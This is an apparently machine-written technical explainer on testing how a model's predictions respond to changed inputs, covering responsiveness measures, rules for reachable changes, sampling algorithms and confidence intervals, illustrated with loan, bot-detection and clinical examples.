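# Measuring and bounding how a model's predictions respond to changed inputs

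## Why an accurate model can still respond wrongly to changed inputs

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case, called the input, and returns a guess about it, called the output. The separate items in the input are features, such as an applicant's income and number of open loans, the pixels of a scan, or the words of a message. The output can be a class ("approve" or "deny"), a score such as a 12% risk of death, or a passage of text. If $x$ is the input and $f$ is the model, the output is $f(x)$. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the known answers in a collection of past cases.

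A model can fit past cases by storing them, so developers keep some cases out of training and measure performance on those. Held-out accuracy is the share of these reserved cases for which $f(x)$ equals the recorded answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat it as a kind of guarantee of the model's aggregate performance on future data, which holds only if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, cite a study in which the accuracy of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, fell from 71% on medical exam questions to 28% on real patient records.

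Held-out accuracy also does not measure how a model's prediction changes when a single input changes. To compute accuracy, a developer evaluates $f$ once at each test input and compares the result with the recorded answer. The calculation never compares the model's outputs for an input $x$ and a changed version of it, $x'$. Suppose that two loan models give identical outputs on all 1,000 test applications, and so have the same held-out accuracy. If the income on one application is raised by 2%, one model may keep its answer while the other reverses it, and their accuracy could not have revealed this difference. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, attribute the problem to learning algorithms fitting *pointwise* mappings, from each input to its own answer. They add that the right answer for $x'$ is often missing. For example, nobody recorded whether this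 applicant would have repaid with a different savings balance.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that such differences arise in practice. They trained the same kind of model several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values of the parameters, and confirmed that the copies scored about equally well on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which are evaluations on purposely chosen or modified inputs, such as pixelated images or text with the gender of the pronouns switched. The copies behaved differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a later account of these experiments, the copies varied far more on the stress tests than on the test set, sometimes by an order of magnitude. A developer who chooses among them by held-out accuracy is in effect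 choosing their response to changed inputs at random. The models are old by now, but the argument applies to models of any size that are selected only by held-out performance.

Sometimes the training data push every accurate model towards the wrong response, so retraining on the same data doesn't help. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink does predict cancer in such photographs, but removing it may change the classifier's output even though the lesion is the same.

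Held-out results do constrain the response when the data are dense enough. *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a counting argument. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and 50 of them have features that a given applicant could come to have. If the model wrongly denies only 30 of the 1,000, it must approve at least 20 of those 50, so the applicant has some route to approval. The argument requires many recorded cases with features the applicant could attain, and it doesn't show how many of the possible changes would lead to approval.

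### Where the changes come from

Inputs change for at least four reasons. One is measurement noise, which changes the input even though the case is the same. Two blood-pressure readings taken a minute apart may differ by a few points, so a model that uses blood pressure receives two different inputs for the same patient.

Inputs also change in ordinary use, because people describe the same thing in different ways and their circumstances change. Gourabathina and colleagues had a language model rewrite patients' messages to sound less sure, with words like "maybe" and "sort of", while the clinical content was meant to stay the same. They report that the treatment recommendations of four language models of GPT-4's generation were more sensitive to such changes of style than those of 36 medical students. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison rests on mutual information,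 which measures how much knowing the answer before the rewording helps predict the answer after it. A model that always answers "no" scores zero on this measure without ever changing its answer, and the models' answers were nearly uniform on two of the three treatment questions. A simple count of changed answers would be easier to interpret.

Strategic manipulation means changing an input to get a better output. Cheon and colleagues give the example of a bot account on a social platform, which may escape detection by shedding followers or posting more often. The operator still needs the account to work, which limits what they can change.

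An attack is a deliberate search for an input on which the model fails. The classic case is an image with pixel changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to change the predicted class. Attacks overlap with strategic manipulation, since a bot operator can also search for such inputs. Attacks and noise call for different tests. Noise is more or less random, so it is useful to measure how often it changes the output, but an attacker needs only one change that works, so a test for attacks has to check whether any such change exists.

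### Too much response, and too little

A bot detector responds too much if a few cosmetic edits to a bot's inputs flip its output to "not a bot." A loan model can respond too little. It may deny an applicant whatever she does, and this fixed prediction shuts her out of credit permanently. Kothari and colleagues therefore want content moderation models to give fixed predictions, so that malicious users cannot evade them, and lending models to show some sensitivity to what applicants do.

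A model that responds too little to changed inputs can be dangerous in a hospital. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They changed vital signs such as breathing rate, glucose and blood pressure from healthy to critical values in patient records, then checked whether the predicted risk rose enough to trigger an alert. The models missed 66% of the injuries in these synthesized cases. This figure is not a rate over real patients, because the researchers built nearly all of the roughly 177,500 cases from five seed records. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the other labels follow from published ranges for vital signs. Still, a model that barely reacts to critically slow breathing is defective, even if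 the exact percentage is disputed.

The same experiments show that a larger response isn't always better. One of the neural networks predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient with no motor response (1 on a six-point scale), and 0.58 for a patient who scored 3 but had the same scores on the other two components of the coma scale. The difference was large but in the wrong direction, since the patient with no motor response should have had the higher predicted risk.

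Making a model less sensitive to every input change does not solve the problem either. Robustness research often favours models whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. Pias and colleagues argue that optimising a clinical model for this property may make it even less sensitive to a patient's decline. They did not test the claim, but it is plausible wherever the limit applies equally to meaningless and important changes. How much a model should respond depends on the input change and the output of concern, so a test has to specify both.

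### Three questions and a definition

Whether an output will change, by how much, and how often are separate questions, and the answer to one may not settle the others. When Pias and colleagues lowered the input for a patient's body temperature below 34 °C, one network's predicted risk rose by only a few hundredths, to between 0.01 and 0.08. The alert threshold was 0.22, so the decision did not change.

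Cheon and colleagues define responsiveness so as to answer "how often". Fix a model $f$ and an input $x$. State which changes are possible and how likely each one is to be drawn (an interaction model), and call the randomly changed input $x'$. Then choose a set of target outputs $\hat{Y}$, the outputs whose appearance is to be counted. Responsiveness is

$$\rho(x) = \Pr\big[f(x') \in \hat{Y}\big],$$

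the probability that a change produces a target output. The target may be welcome ("approve") or unwelcome ("not a bot"), so a high value is good news in one application and bad news in another.

The worst-case counterpart answers "will it":

$$\rho^{\max}(x) = \max_{x'} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') \in \hat{Y}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the maximum runs over every input reachable from $x$. The result is therefore 1 if any reachable input gives a target output, and 0 if none does. A value of 1 is the worst case when the target is a failure, but it is a good result for a loan applicant when the target is approval.

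We can quantify how much the prediction changes with a separate measure, such as the difference $f(x') - f(x)$ when the output is a score, or include the size of the change in the target set. For example, if $\hat{Y}$ contains all scores at least 0.1 above the original, $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the score rises by at least 0.1.

An invented example illustrates all three. An applicant has three open loans and savings in the lowest of three bands. She can repay any number of the loans, and she can stay in her savings band or move up one or two. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 reachable inputs, including the one in which she changes nothing. The model adds one point for each loan repaid and one for each band she moves up, and returns "approve" at four points or more.

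| Loans repaid | Same savings band | Up one band | Up two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, deny | 1, deny | 2, deny |
| 1 | 1, deny | 2, deny | 3, deny |
| 2 | 2, deny | 3, deny | 4, approve |
| 3 | 3, deny | 4, approve | 5, approve |

Three of the twelve inputs lead to approval. If all twelve are equally likely to be drawn, $\rho(x) = 3/12 = 0.25$, and the worst-case value is 1. Her score rises by 2.5 points on average and by 5 at most.

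Cheon and colleagues draw the possible actions with equal probability by default, because they want the test to cover all of them and not only the likely ones. The figure 0.25 is therefore not her chance of getting the loan. If large repayments are rare in real life, and the three inputs that lead to approval have a total probability of 0.06, then $\rho(x)$ computed with the real-life probabilities is 0.06. The worst-case value is still 1, since it depends only on which inputs are reachable.

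In this example, repaying all three loans alone earns three points, and climbing two bands alone earns two. Neither is enough for approval, so a tester who changed one feature at a time would see only denials and might wrongly conclude that the prediction is fixed. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) states formally that if no change to any single feature alters an unfavourable output, either the prediction is fixed or altering it requires changing two or more features together.

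### What queries can establish

Filling in the table requires only black-box access, the ability to submit an input and read the output, which may be all an outside auditor has. The list of reachable inputs depends on the applicant and not on the model, so a tester can draw it up once and run it through any number of competing models. Some methods need more access. Pias and colleagues, for instance, generated a few of their test cases by following the gradient of the model's error, the direction in which the error grows fastest, which they computed from the model itself.

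Querying all twelve inputs gives a worst-case guarantee, which is a proof about every change in the stated set. If all twelve had come back "deny", the applicant's prediction would certainly be fixed, as long as the list of reachable inputs is right. Kothari and colleagues use this logic in their check. It returns "yes" if it finds a reachable input with the target output, "no" if it covers the whole set without finding one, and otherwise abstains. Abstaining avoids a wrong "no" after an incomplete search. Nine of the twelve inputs lead to denial, so a tester who stopped after nine queries could have seen only denials.

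For most real inputs the list is too long to complete, and with a continuous feature such as exact income no number of queries will complete it. The tester can instead draw changes at random and make a probabilistic guarantee, which is a statement about the rate at a stated confidence. For example, a second applicant might have a vast reachable set from which eleven independent draws all return "deny". If $\rho(x)$ were 0.25 or higher, the probability of this result would be at most $0.75^{11}$, about 0.042. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $\rho(x)$ is below 0.25, but not that it is zero. A single "approve" would have proved that the worst-case value is 1. Random sampling can't establish that a change of output is impossible unless the draws happen to cover the whole set.

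Whether a low rate of flipped outputs is acceptable depends on who or what is changing the inputs. An operator may well accept sensor noise that flips the output once in 1,000 readings. At the same rate, an attacker who can submit 5,000 random variations has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that flips the output.

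## Specifying which changes to test

Every value of $\rho(x)$ depends on a list of possible changes that someone has to write. For a loan applicant, the list has to exclude growing younger and having money in a savings account that doesn't exist. If these rules are wrong, the tester will measure the model's response to changes that never happen, or miss some that do.

Cheon and colleagues give the list a standard form. Their interaction model for an input $x$ is a pair, $I(x) = (A(x), P_{x,\cdot})$. The action set $A(x)$ contains every change that a person or process can make directly. An action $a$ is a row of numbers, one per feature, each giving the amount to add to that feature. Repaying one loan, for example, is −1 in the position for open loans and 0 everywhere else. The distribution $P_{x,a}$ describes the downstream effects, which are the further changes that follow from $a$. The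 input after the change, called the reachable point, is

$$x' = x + a + \varepsilon, \qquad a \in A(x), \quad \varepsilon \sim P_{x,a}.$$

An action $a$ belongs to the action set if it meets three conditions:

$$a_j \in A_j(x) \text{ for every feature } j, \qquad G(x,a) \le 0, \qquad H(x,a) = 0.$$

Here $a_j$ is the change to feature $j$, and $A_j(x)$ contains the amounts by which that feature can change when considered alone. The inequalities $G$ and equations $H$ then remove the combinations that break a rule involving several features.

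Downstream effects can be certain or random. When Cheon and colleagues tested a score used to allocate liver transplants, the action was to give a simulated patient a cancer diagnosis. One of their interaction models then added complications. A patient developed kidney trouble with probability 0.3 and was hospitalized with probability 0.4. Kidney trouble multiplied the patient's creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood) by a random factor between 1.2 and 1.8. The same action could therefore lead to different inputs, so $\rho(x)$ averages over these outcomes as well as over the actions.

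### Writing the rules as equations

Most rules about people's records belong to a few classes. The examples below come mainly from *Feature Responsiveness Scores* and Kothari and colleagues, rewritten in uniform notation.

| Rule | Example | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants stays the same | $a_j = 0$ |
| Monotonicity | "Has applied before" can only go from no (0) to yes (1) | $a_j \ge 0$ |
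| Integrality | Late payments are a whole number from 0 to 12 | $x_j + a_j \in \{0, 1, \dots, 12\}$ |
| One-hot encoding | Housing is exactly one of own, rent or other | $x_j + a_j \in \{0,1\}$ for each column $j$, and $\sum_j (x_j + a_j) = 1$ |
| Ordinal encoding | The highest degree can only go up | $x_J + a_J \in \{v_k : k \ge i\}$ |
| If-then rule | No savings balance without a savings account | $0 \le x_k + a_k \le M(x_j + a_j)$ |
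| Linked features | A longer account history raises age | $\varepsilon_{\text{age}} = a_{\text{history}}$ |

Immutability, monotonicity and integrality each concern a single feature, so they go into $A_j(x)$. One-hot encoding needs a joint rule because it splits one category into several yes/no columns, exactly one of which must be 1. Three housing columns have eight possible patterns of 0 and 1, but only three are valid. Moving from renting to owning changes the renting column by −1 and the owning column by +1. Flipping the columns independently would test the model on invalid inputs, such as a person who both owns and rents the same home.

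In the ordinal rule, $J$ is the group of columns that encode the ranked category, $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are its valid patterns from lowest to highest, and $v_i$ is the current pattern. The rule also works for columns that record a series of thresholds. The bot-detection data of Cheon and colleagues have four such columns, which record whether an account is older than 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days. Only five of the 16 possible patterns are valid, since an account older than 730 days is also older than 365. If accounts can only get older, an account in the second-lowest band can stay there or move to any of the three higher bands.

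In the if-then rule, $M$ is the largest balance the tester allows. If the applicant has no account, $x_j + a_j = 0$, so the balance must be zero. If she has one, the balance can be anything up to $M$.

Nobody can change their age directly, but it rises as their account gets older, so a test that increases account age needs to include the downstream effect on age. Cheon and colleagues let a linked feature such as age change by any fixed multiple of the original change, or by at least or at most that multiple. If a second feature also counts years, such as time at the current address, the test should not add the same years to age twice.

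These equations are easy to get wrong, and some published interaction models contain mistakes. Kothari and colleagues print their rule for employment and weekly working hours with the two sides swapped, so as written it allows an unemployed person to have a 40-hour week. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* describes the link between account history and age correctly in words, but its inequality only requires that the account be no older than its holder, so a 30-year-old could gain two years of history and remain 30. Cheon and colleagues state in one appendix that a bot's count of posted links rises by at most the number of new posts, and in another that it rises by at least that number. The software may well implement all three rules correctly. A reviewer can catch such errors by testing the code on a few impossible changes and checking that it rejects them.

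Leaving out a rule can also change the conclusion. Kothari and colleagues examined a logistic regression model on home-equity credit applications, where 77.8% of denied applicants had some route to approval under the full set of rules. A search method that applied only the simplest rules, such as immutability and integrality, returned a supposed route for 99.9% of denied applicants, and for 95.5% the route broke one of the omitted rules. Adding monotonicity lowered these figures to 85.9% and 41.1%. The remaining violations were of joint rules, which this method couldn't handle.

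No list of this kind captures every limit on what a particular person can change. Kothari and colleagues use *inherent* constraints, which apply to everyone and which a tester can identify from the dataset's description. A real applicant faces further limits, such as rent and illness, so her true action set is smaller. If the model denies her at every point the inherent constraints allow, it also denies her at every point she can really reach. An approval somewhere in the larger set doesn't prove that she can get approved, because she may be unable to reach that point. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag models that leave people with no way to get approved, but advise against using them to certify that a model is safe.

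### An interaction model for one applicant

Suppose a 58-year-old applicant has held her account for four years, has three open loans, and has no savings account. The lender wants to know what she could change within two years. She can wait up to two years before reapplying, repay any number of her loans, open a savings account, and save up to \$5,000 in steps of \$1,000.

| Feature | Now | Direct action | Joint rule or downstream effect |
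|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age | 58 | $a_1 = 0$ | $\varepsilon_1 = a_2$ |
| 2. Years of account history | 4 | $a_2 \in \{0, 1, 2\}$ | none |
| 3. Open loans | 3 | $a_3 \in \{-3, -2, -1, 0\}$ | none |
| 4. Has a savings account | 0 | $a_4 \in \{0, 1\}$ | none |
| 5. Savings, in thousands of dollars | 0 | $a_5 \in \{0, 1, \dots, 5\}$ | $x_5 + a_5 \le 5(x_4 + a_4)$; if she has savings, $\varepsilon_5 = -1$ with probability 0.1 |

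The random effect on savings stands for an unexpected bill of \$1,000. One possible action is $a = (0, 1, -2, 1, 3)$, in which she waits a year, repays two loans, opens the account and saves \$3,000. If the bill arrives, $\varepsilon = (1, 0, 0, 0, -1)$, and the reachable point is $x' = (59, 5, 1, 1, 2)$.

There are three choices for waiting and four for loans. The savings features allow seven combinations: no account, or an account holding one of six amounts. So the action set contains 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 actions.

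Now take an invented model that approves applicants who are under 60, have at most one open loan and hold at least \$3,000. Without the bill, 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 84 actions would lead to approval. Four of these leave her with exactly \$3,000, so each succeeds only with probability 0.9. If all actions are equally likely, then

$$\rho(x) = \frac{8 + 4 \times 0.9}{84} \approx 0.138.$$

If the tester forgets that waiting raises her age, a two-year wait no longer makes her lose the loan, and the result rises to 0.207. If the tester keeps the age link but forgets the savings rule, the list grows to 144 actions, 60 of which put money in an account that doesn't exist. The result is then 0.161, although the model is the same in all three calculations.

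### Images, sensors and text

Cheon and colleagues assume that each feature has a meaning of its own, as income does and the brightness of a single pixel does not. No one can write an if-then rule for pixel 4,071. For images, researchers often use a norm ball instead, which is the set of all images within a chosen distance $r$ of the original:

$$\{x + a : \|a\|_p \le r\}.$$

The norm $\|a\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any pixel, so an image belongs to the ball if no pixel differs from the original by more than $r$. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In an interaction model, the ball is an action set without downstream effects.

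A norm ball is convenient for studying attacks because it includes every pattern of small changes, even those no camera would produce. But it leaves out many ordinary changes that a person would hardly notice. A common radius for $p = \infty$ is 8/255, or about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at an edge white, a change of 1, about 32 times the radius. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to data corruption, meaning unintended changes such as blur, rain, snow, shifts in brightness and faults in transmission. A tester can give each corruption its own setting, such as a rotation of up to 10 degrees either way. The tests then cover only the corruptions the tester thought to include, and testers often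 apply them one at a time, although a camera may be out of focus in the rain.

Sensor noise occurs without any action, so $a = 0$ and all the change is in $\varepsilon$. The tester can measure it by taking several readings of the same thing in quick succession and recording their spread. Repeat readings from one device don't reveal a fault that shifts them all by the same amount, and they reveal little about slow drift, a failed sensor or a typing error. If several features come from one instrument, their errors may also be correlated, and a separate noise distribution for each feature would not capture this.

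A tester may mislabel a meaningful change as noise. For the liver-transplant test, Cheon and colleagues built another interaction model to represent natural variation in laboratory results. It always raises a measure of clotting time, by 0.1 to 0.3, and always lowers sodium, by 2 to 5 units. But repeated measurements of a stable patient would vary in both directions. The simulated changes look more like those in a patient whose liver is getting worse, for whom a different prediction may be correct.

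For text, the usual substitute is a paraphrase set, a list of rewritten versions of the same message. People write some of these by hand, and language models generate many of them, as when Gourabathina and colleagues used one to make patients' messages sound less sure. The plus sign in $x + a + \varepsilon$ is not literal for text, since nobody can add a number to a sentence. Cheon and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in four ways: with misspellings, as a role play, in Chinese and in French. They also count the randomness in the language model's replies as a downstream effect, although it arises after the input is complete. The resulting rate therefore mixes the effect of the rewording with the variation that the original wording would produce. Running the original prompt the same number of times separates the two.

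A paraphrase set contains only the wordings its author generated, so it omits nearly all the possible wordings of any real message. It can also include rewrites that change the meaning. A role-play framing may change what the user is asking for, and a translation can lose a dose or a negation. Someone has to read at least a sample of the rewritten messages and remove those with a different meaning, or the test will record correct changes of output as failures.

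### How likely each change is

Two testers who agree on which changes are possible can still report different rates, like the 0.25 and 0.06 in the earlier loan example. If they give all actions equal probability, called uniform sampling, the rate depends heavily on the limits of the set.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* reports a case where this is easy to calculate. The model denied an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. It would approve her only if this fraction, her credit utilisation, fell below 0.504 or was between 0.651 and 0.677. The table gives $\rho(x)$ for uniform draws from different ranges, assuming that no value above 0.99 leads to approval.

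| Allowed utilisation | Length of the range that leads to approval | $\rho(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.99 | 0.530 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 to 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 to 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1.50 | 0.530 | 0.35 |

A tester who believes the applicant can repay all her debt reports that 54% of the possible changes lead to approval, while one who believes she can only halve it reports about 6%. If the lender wanted at least 10%, the model would pass under the first belief and fail under the second. Letting utilisation rise to 1.50, beyond the credit limit, lowers the result from 54% to 35% because it adds changes that don't help her.

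The last row also contradicts a claim in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. The paper describes its score, the share of changes to one feature that succeed, as an upper bound on the true responsiveness when the tester applies only constraints that hold for everyone. This is true of the worst-case value $\rho^{\max}$, because a larger set of changes can only add routes to approval, but the share can rise or fall as the set grows. If the applicant can't go above 0.99, the looser range gives a score of 0.35, when the correct score is 0.54.

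Even including "no change" among the tested changes can change the rate. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* excludes it, while Kothari and colleagues include it in the action set. If a denied applicant's only option is to add a guarantor, and doing so gets her approved, the rate is 1 without "no change" and 0.5 with it.

"Uniform" also has no fixed meaning until the tester chooses a scale. Suppose an applicant's income could be anywhere from \$30,000 to \$300,000, and the model approves her at \$60,000 or more. If every dollar amount is equally likely, $\rho(x)$ is 240/270, or 0.89. If income is instead uniform on a logarithmic scale, $\rho(x)$ is $\log 5 / \log 10$, about 0.70. Norm balls have a less obvious version of this problem. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and only $0.99^{3072}$ of a straight-line ball's volume, less than a trillionth, lies within 99% of its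 radius. Uniform draws from the ball therefore almost always test changes of nearly the maximum size.

Cheon and colleagues argue for covering all actions equally because a tester may not know in advance which ones will expose a failure. This argument is convincing for bot operators and other people who adapt, because how rarely they used a trick last year is poor evidence of how often they will use it once they learn that it works. It is also convincing for checking whether a lender is shutting people out, because an applicant's route to credit matters even if few people have taken it.

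Uniform sampling is a poor way to estimate how often a model will fail in use. Software engineers call the frequencies of different inputs in use the *operational profile*. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that tests which ignore this profile are likely to waste effort on failures that users will rarely or never meet. In a companion paper, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), the same group divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the model fails in each, and weights the cells by how often their inputs occur. For example, if a model fails on 20% of inputs in a cell that receives 1% of all inputs, and on 0.1% of the rest, its failure rate in use is about 0.3%. Weighting the two groups equally would give about 10%. Operators need the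 weighted figure for sensor noise and everyday rewording, where nobody is searching for a failure.

But observed frequencies are hard to obtain. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks resemble the first test nine times in ten would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. In the evaluation, the model's inferred reliability also changed substantially with the assumed mix, but the mixes were illustrative rather than measured. Records from real use also have gaps, because some groups of users appear rarely, privacy rules limit what a company may keep, and people give feedback selectively. Any change missing from the records gets a probability of zero, even if it is possible.

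A tester can query the model before settling on a distribution of changes, because the model's output at a given $x'$ doesn't depend on how likely that input is. If she keeps the outputs from a uniform sample, she can later reweight them to match the frequencies seen in use. This works well only if the sample includes enough of the common changes.

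## Estimating how often the output changes

The 58-year-old applicant has only 84 possible actions, but five more features with ten possible values each would raise that to 8.4 million. When there are too many actions to check them all, the tester draws reachable points at random and estimates $\rho(x)$ from the share that give a target output.

### Drawing changes that obey the rules

Changing every feature at random usually breaks some rule that links the features. Cheon and colleagues handle this with a five-step algorithm that uses rejection sampling, which means proposing random changes and discarding any that break a rule.

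1. Group the features. Each feature starts in a group of its own. For every joint rule and every downstream effect, merge all the groups that contain a feature it involves.
2. Propose an action for one group. Draw a change for each feature from the amounts it allows on its own, so that the proposal already respects bounds, whole numbers and one-way changes.
3. Check the proposal against the group's joint rules. If it breaks one, discard it and propose again for the same group.
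4. Add the group's downstream effects. Calculate those that are certain, and draw the random ones from $P_{x,a}$.
5. When every group has a valid change, combine them into one reachable point $x'$. Repeat until there are $n$ points, then query the model at each.

The applicant's five features form three groups. Account history and age are grouped because they are linked, "has an account" and the balance are grouped because of the savings rule, and open loans form their own group. Suppose the algorithm draws a two-year wait and the repayment of all three loans. For the savings group, it proposes \$4,000 without an account, rejects that, and then proposes \$4,000 with an account. If no unexpected bill arrives, the reachable point is $x' = (60, 6, 0, 1, 4)$. The invented model from the earlier example denies her at this point because she is no longer under 60.

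Step 3 uses a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. For example, the bot-detection data has four account-age columns, and an account in the second-lowest band has the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0. A proposal that changes only the third column gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The program has a yes/no unknown for each valid pattern and requires exactly one "yes". No valid pattern matches 1, 0, 1, 0, so the solver proves that there is no solution and the algorithm discards the proposal.

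Grouping makes rejection sampling practical. In the savings group, 7 of the 12 possible proposals are valid. With ten separate groups like it, an algorithm that proposed changes to all ten at once and discarded the whole proposal after any violation would succeed with probability $(7/12)^{10}$, or about 0.5%, so each reachable point would take about 219 complete proposals on average. If the algorithm instead redraws each group separately until it is valid, it needs an average of about 17 single-group proposals per point. Each check also involves fewer features, and for a very small group the algorithm can list the valid changes and draw from the list without rejecting anything. The sample still covers all the actions equally, because any valid change in one group is compatible with any valid change in another.

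The saving disappears if one rule ties most of the features together, as a fixed monthly budget might. Rejection also fails when continuous features must satisfy an equation. If three spending shares must add up to exactly 100%, random proposals will almost never satisfy the rule, so the tester has to draw two shares and calculate the third.

Any error in the list of rules carries over to the groups. In the bot-detection study, Cheon and colleagues describe the four account-age columns as linked, but their table of rules puts each column in a separate group with no rule between them. A sampler that followed the table would produce accounts that are both older than 730 days and younger than 365 days. A reviewer can check for this kind of error by reading a few dozen sampled points.

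The published pseudocode also mishandles duplicates. It collects points in a set, which keeps only one copy of each, and stops when the set contains $n$ points. Implemented literally, it would run forever if the tester asked for 29 points and the applicant had only 12 reachable ones. It would also count a likely point only once, however often it was drawn. The statistics below assume independent draws with duplicates kept, so the tester should store the points in a list.

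### One sample for many models

A random sample of reachable inputs, like a complete list of them, can be reused across any number of models. *Statistical Inference for Responsiveness Verification* mentions this reuse among the approach's advantages, along with the concrete counterexamples that a sample provides. If a bot detector returns "not a bot" at a sampled point, a developer can examine that point and reuse it to test the next version.

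Comparing models on the same points is also fairer, because no model gets an easier sample than another. But picking the best of many models on one sample introduces a bias. Cheon and colleagues compared 901 bot detectors. Suppose all 901 had a true rate of 0.1 for some account, and the tester drew 29 points. Each model would have a probability of $0.9^{29}$, about 4.7%, of giving no target output, so we would expect about 42 of them to look perfect. The tester should therefore measure the winning model on a fresh sample.

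### From a count to an interval

Call a draw a hit if the model's output is in the target set. With $k$ hits in $n$ draws, the estimate is

$$\hat\rho_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) \in \hat Y\big] = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The estimate $\hat\rho$ is right on average, but it can be far off for any one sample. If 3 of 100 draws are hits, $\hat\rho$ is 0.03, but the true rate may well be 0.02 or 0.06.

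The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of rates that are compatible with the count. Independent draws from one person's reachable points follow a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as $k$ would have a probability of only $\alpha/2$, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as $k$ would be that improbable. With $\alpha = 0.05$ this gives a 95% interval. In closed form it is

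$$\Big[\,B_{\alpha/2}(k,\, n-k+1),\;\; B_{1-\alpha/2}(k+1,\, n-k)\,\Big],$$

where $B_q(a,b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, a function that spreadsheets and statistics packages provide. The lower limit is 0 when $k = 0$, and the upper limit is 1 when $k = n$.

For 3 hits in 100 draws, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.006 to 0.085. The textbook shortcut, $\hat\rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)/n}$, gives −0.003 to 0.063, which includes impossible negative rates and has too low an upper limit. With no hits, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known to be 0. Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every sample size and every true rate, though it is often a little wider than necessary.

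The interval's width depends on the number of hits as well as on $n$. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* proves that the interval it uses is widest when half the draws are hits and narrowest when none or all of them are. The Clopper–Pearson interval behaves the same way. A tester who wants a 95% interval no wider than 0.1 for any number of hits needs 402 draws. If none of those draws are hits, the interval is less than 0.01 wide. Guaranteeing a width of at most 0.05 takes 1,574 draws, about four times as many.

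### Testing against a threshold

Often the tester only needs to know whether the rate is below a threshold $\tau$. An operator may want fewer than 10% of a bot's possible changes to get it past the detector. Cheon and colleagues set this up as a one-sided test:

$$H_0: \rho(x) \ge \tau \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \rho(x) < \tau.$$

The tester starts from $H_0$ and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under it. In practice, she computes a one-sided upper limit and claims that the rate is below $\tau$ if

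$$B_{1-\alpha}(k+1,\, n-k) < \tau.$$

If the true rate is $\tau$ or more, this procedure leads to a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. For 3 hits in 100 draws and $\alpha = 0.05$, the upper limit is 0.076. The tester can claim that the rate is below 0.1, but not that it is below 0.05, even though her estimate is 0.03.

Too small a sample can't support the claim at all. The best possible result is no hits, and the upper limit is then $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$. Setting this below $\tau$ and rearranging gives

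$$n > \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\tau)}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, this requires at least 29 draws for $\tau = 0.1$ and 299 for $\tau = 0.01$. The minimum is roughly $3/\tau$, so a threshold of one in a million needs about three million draws. If any draw is a hit, the tester needs more draws to make the same claim.

| Hits | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.05$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 draws | 59 draws | 299 draws |
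| 1 | 46 draws | 93 draws | 473 draws |
| 2 | 61 draws | 124 draws | 628 draws |

The tester has to choose one of these sample sizes before she starts. Suppose she draws 29 points and, if she sees one hit, adds 17 more to reach the 46 that allow one hit. If the true rate is 0.1, the probability that she makes a false claim is 4.7% after 29 points and 2.5% after 46. The total is 7.2%, above the 5% limit for each row of the table, and it keeps growing if she continues down the table.

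Cheon and colleagues test a model that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested. They call a prediction fixed when the test finds a rate below 0.1, but any rate above zero means the prediction can change. Their interaction model lets the counts in a criminal record fall by any amount, and if prior arrests fall to zero, the other counts must too. For a defendant with five prior arrests, two felonies, three misdemeanours, one violent offence and one fine, these rules allow 241 versions of the record, only one of which is clear. If only the clear record would change her prediction, $\rho(x)$ is 1/241, or 0.4%, and a test with 29 draws would still classify the prediction as fixed 89% of the time.

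### Power, and the meaning of a failed test

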